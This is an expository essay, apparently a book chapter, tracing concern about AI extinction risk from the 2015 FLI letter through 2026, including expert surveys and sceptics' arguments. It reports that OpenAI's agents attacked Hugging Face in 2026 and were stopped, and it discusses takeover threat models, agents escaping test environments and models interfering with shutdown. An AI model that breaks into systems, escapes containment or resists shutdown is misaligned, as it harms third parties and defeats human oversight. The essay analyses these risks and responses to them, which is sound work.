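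Elon Musk recommended the book that August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A sceptic could dismiss him as another outsider because he ran car and rocket companies. The physicist Max Tegmark and others founded a charity, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), in 2014. In January 2015 it brought outsiders and AI researchers together in Puerto Rico. Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Vinge and the founders of the AI company DeepMind attended, as did Bart Selman, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden, who had all been on the 2009 panel.

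FLI published an open letter alongside the meeting, and more than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook. They asked for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter did not mention extinction or superintelligence, so sceptics could easily sign it, and the number of signatures is poor evidence of how many people feared a takeover. But the signatories did treat getting machines to do what people want as an unsolved research problem. Samuel had not accepted this in 1960, because he thought that a machine's intentions were simply its programmer's.

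By that summer, FLI had chosen 37 such research projects from about 300 applications. Musk had given the institute $10 million for this research, compared with the £4,000 Michie had asked for in 1972.

### The Asilomar principles

FLI held its next large meeting at Asilomar in January 2017. Ten months earlier, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go, which many experts had expected to take another decade. The meeting's participants voted on proposed principles and kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers later signed these principles.

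The signatories agreed that, without a consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. They also agreed that planning for catastrophic risks should match their "expected impact", which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. By that rule, a 1% chance of losing 8 billion lives counts as 80 million deaths. A low likelihood, which the 2009 panel had found reassuring, was therefore no longer enough on its own to justify doing nothing.

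California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but they were not binding. Another principle was that AI teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but companies whose leaders had signed were soon racing each other.

### The 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no laboratory announced a pause. Geoffrey Hinton, who had done much of the early work on neural networks, left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

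On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement saying that preventing human extinction by AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and ...". *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that over 350 people signed it. They included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun, who had shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

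The people building the most advanced systems had therefore conceded that their work might contribute to human extinction. Signing did not require them to agree on how likely that was or what anyone should do about it, which is probably why so many could sign. The sentence also avoided the old argument about ranking these risks by using the word "alongside", which puts AI, disease and nuclear war on the same level.

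By then officials were discussing the subject in the White House and 10 Downing Street, according to *Big bang, low bar*. Britain invited governments, companies and researchers to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. China and the United States signed the resulting declaration, which refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and to "unintended issues of control". The countries did not agree to binding limits on AI development, but they supported a regular scientific report, which Bengio would chair. Britain and the United States also announced institutes to test advanced models.

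Official interest then faded. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

### What AI researchers told pollsters

Surveys give a rough idea of what researchers believed while these public positions were changing. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts how good or bad human-level machines would be for humanity in the long run (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2016). AI Impacts later surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

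| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 18% (mean) |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% (median) |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 10% (median) |

The first row is not comparable with the others, because a few very high answers raise a mean much more than a median. The answers also depended on who was asked. Participants at a conference on human-level AI gave an average of 24%, while a group drawn from the 100 most cited AI researchers gave 8%. In a more extreme case, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50% from a Harvard audience before a public event on the subject, although the question was only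 slightly changed from the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

The 2016 respondents also gave a median of 10% to an outcome that was bad but not extremely bad, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), and 48% of them wanted society to give more priority to research on AI's risks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that gave people different versions of a question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The medians were 5% for any cause involving AI, 5% for the next 100 years and 10% for human inability to control AI. The last figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction. No one person gave inconsistent answers, since different people answered each version, but the groups were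 random and their answers should have been compatible. Naming a mechanism apparently made the disaster seem more likely.

A bigger problem is that answers to the timing questions depended heavily on wording. In the latest survey, the median date by which machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. But when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the survey couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap. If wording changes people's answers this much, they probably don't hold a firm view about a 5% or 10% chance of extinction either.

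Low response rates are a common objection. A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that unconcerned researchers had ignored the invitation. In the latest survey, about 51% of the 1,489 people who answered the extinction questions, or about 760 people, gave at least a 10% chance. The survey can't show how the others contacted would have answered. In the worst case, if none of them would have given a chance that high, the share would fall to about 4% of the 19,874 addresses contacted.

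AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the 2023 survey invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey's wording and the influence of the effective altruism movement, but that influence cannot easily explain the answers of people who had barely considered the subject.

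A median also hides how much researchers disagree. In a survey from December 2024, apparently the same one, a quarter of them put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

### Arguments, progress and money

The median estimate of the danger was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so researchers' private estimates hadn't risen before the 2023 statement. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that their median date for human-level machines moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers who had considered the risk substantial but distant therefore had less reason to leave it to others.

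Improvements in the arguments do not explain well why governments acted when they did. Good had described the intelligence explosion by 1959, and Minsky had warned about carelessly chosen goals in 1984. Bostrom strengthened the case in 2014, but governments did little for another nine years.

Money and organisation explain more of how the worry reached governments. FLI organised the Puerto Rico and Asilomar meetings and the letter calling for a pause, and it paid for research that let young scientists make a career in the subject. Michie had tried and failed to keep a similar group together in the 1970s. But money and organisation are not the full explanation, since people chose to sign the letter and Hinton gave up a job to speak about the danger.

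The events of 2025 and 2026 help to separate the causes. Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, drawing on Bloomberg, describes how people who feared a catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of two years, while attention shifted to AI's economic effects. They regained attention after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The arguments stayed much the same throughout and the organisations still existed, so the timing probably depended most on what AI systems could do and had now done. Organisation then helped turn individual worries into a public position quickly, and newly worried researchers could use the existing arguments to explain what they were seeing.

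### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, another member of the 2009 panel, gave the best-known reply to the new publicity in March 2015, when he was chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

The serious argument behind the joke is that this work should wait, because people cannot usefully solve a problem before they know its details and could spend the effort on a real one, such as workers losing their jobs. History gives him some support, since safety rules written in 1972 would have suited the wrong kind of program.

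But overpopulation gives a long warning. If 1,000 settlers landed on Mars and their number doubled every 25 years, they would need 500 years to reach a billion, and every generation could see the problem coming. Good argued that machines might improve too quickly to give such a warning. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. His comparison fits better now that several companies openly aim to build superintelligence.

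Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had also served on the panel, objected to Müller and Bostrom's choice of experts and ran his own poll in 2016. He asked 193 fellows of AAAI when people would achieve superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition, and 80 (41%) answered. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never happen. Etzioni concluded that the experts did not consider superintelligence a threat to humanity.

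This was strong evidence that eminent researchers thought superintelligence was far off, but Etzioni had not asked whether it would be dangerous, as Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out in a published reply. His longest option, "more than 25 years", was also too broad. Müller and Bostrom had found a median date of 2040 to 2050 for human-level machines, so many people who agreed with that would have chosen this option in 2016, along with anyone who expected superintelligence in the year 3000.

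In 2020 Etzioni improved on the panel by naming developments that would change his mind. The warning signs he proposed included fully self-driving cars and programs that set up their own learning problems.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The charge that this worry is a distraction became prominent in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. The strongest form of the argument is that legislators can pass only a few laws, so a parliament that debates extinction may neglect biased hiring software, fake pornography and wrongful arrests based on face recognition. Companies may welcome talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful and encourages rules that small rivals cannot afford. LeCun similarly thinks the risk of an unstoppable takeover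 is overblown, and TVW quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this charge. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

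In the first and third experiments, headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which all the groups still rated as more likely than an existential catastrophe.

In one contrary result, from the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, with an unadjusted P value of 0.45. From those two figures, the true effect in the third experiment was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

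So a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary people forget about present harms. The experiments can't show the effect of years of such headlines, because participants answered right after a single reading. The participants were also members of a paid online panel, not the legislators, research funders and editors whose choices matter most to the critics. A person can rate two dangers highly at once, but a legislature that spends a month on one bill has less time for others. The critics' charge could therefore still apply to governments, even if it doesn't apply to the public.

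The public seems to want both. In a poll covered by the Los Angeles Times in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten Americans said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many want it to protect workers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. This is almost the reverse of what the critics feared.

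### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most developed sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. Such technologies change the world a great deal, but slowly, because companies have to turn a new method into products, and then hospitals, banks and factories have to reorganise their work around those products. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous, which gives people time to correct what goes wrong.

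Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. Even an extremely capable machine gains power over people only if they give it access to money, equipment and decisions. Good organisations do not give this access to a system that hasn't proved itself in less important work. Engineers can limit what it may do, monitor it, and build in automatic cut-offs, as they do with other hazardous equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, meaning defences that work even if some attacks succeed, to restricting who may build AI. They warn that such restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society depending on a single barrier.

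This argument is stronger than Ng's because it does not depend on superintelligence being impossible or far off. It also addresses Turing's unsupported step from intelligence to control. Its weakness is that the most advanced systems start work inside the companies that build them, long before any hospital adopts them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face rather than earning its trust through years of reliable service. If AI speeds up its own development, slow adoption elsewhere will do little to slow it. But people did stop those agents, and OpenAI responded with the kind of monitoring and cut-offs that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

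### From rival dangers to routes

Joy, Rees and the participants at Oxford in 2008 mostly compared engineered disease, computer attacks and superintelligence as separate dangers. Governments and companies now assess them together, because an AI system may cause harm through an engineered disease or a computer attack.

The Bletchley declaration singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. According to the report, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise tracked biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and set levels at which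 each requires stronger protection. Google DeepMind's rules of that year also covered models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down.

Hinton uses the same reasoning. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying AI will be able to design "very nasty viruses, biological viruses, as well as computer viruses". Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagines a superintelligent system tricking a laboratory worker into making such a virus. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, doubts it would be that simple. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he says that temperature, order and surroundings all have to be right, and that if designing working biology were easy, designing drugs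 would be easy too. This difficulty helps protect people from both terrorists and machines, but it offers less protection against whichever is more skilled and patient.

Treating these dangers together also makes some of the old argument about which is greater unnecessary. Suppose the chance of a disastrous plague is 2% from terrorists and 1% from a machine that has escaped control. If a rule requiring companies to check every order for synthetic DNA stops half of both kinds of attempt, it removes 1.5 percentage points of risk. Officials can support the rule even if they disagree about which danger is greater.

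Misuse and loss of control require some different safeguards, however. To prevent misuse, developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, on the assumption that the user is the threat and the model will cooperate. To prevent loss of control, they have to plan for a model that does not cooperate. A model's hacking skill matters in both cases, because a criminal can use it to attack a bank and an agent can use it to leave a test environment.

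### Calls to stop and the latest warnings

In October 2025 FLI published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed within days, including Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. This is the kind of relinquishment Joy proposed, but it covers only one of his three technologies and has conditions for ending it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty for this purpose, and concedes that it would need to cover all the relevant companies and governments.

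Some researchers at the companies have since given stronger warnings than their employers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing recklessly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from current models low.

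Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training models on people's judgements that made chatbots such as ChatGPT possible. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. On 9 November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By takeover he meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person facing the US military. He thought the odds would be roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expected them to be more careful, and stressed that he had no model for calculating a number.

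In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). A steady risk of 4% a year would add up to only about 11.5% over three years, so his figures imply that the risk rises to nearly 6% in each of the second and third years. One reason is that he expects AI to speed up AI research. Between September and November he raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds, partly because of how much mathematics AI had produced in October.

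His warning is harder to dismiss than Musk's was in 2014, because he knows the technology and sits on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, but that does not make the number reliable. Infobae repeats Gizmodo's point that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from urgency, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that. Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable. That is a fair demand, and Christiano's three-year limit partly meets it, but the absence of a takeover by November 2029 would hardly show that a 15% forecast was wrong.

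Hinton introduced the lecture and said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things", a point Bostrom made in 2014. Forbes Australia reported his view that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to control it. He has usually put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, though he admits that nobody knows how to estimate it. But he is less gloomy than his reputation suggests. In TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off*, he says his gut feeling is that "we're still in control", and that a big effort might work.

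Other experts still rank the danger lower. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who shared a stage with Hinton in August, objected to both "doomerism" and utopian talk, according to Egan's *Godfather of AI* (2026). In an October poll of 103 AI researchers, a sample too small for precise percentages, most saw the major risks in how people use AI, although about 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system could seriously threaten humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) also reports that nearly four in ten wanted to slow the most advanced AI development.

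Governments are listening, but they have other priorities. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage. Hinton was scheduled to brief the European Union's 27 leaders in Dublin on 13 November, at their first summit devoted to AI. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports that most of the leaders had come to discuss how to catch up with the United States and China.
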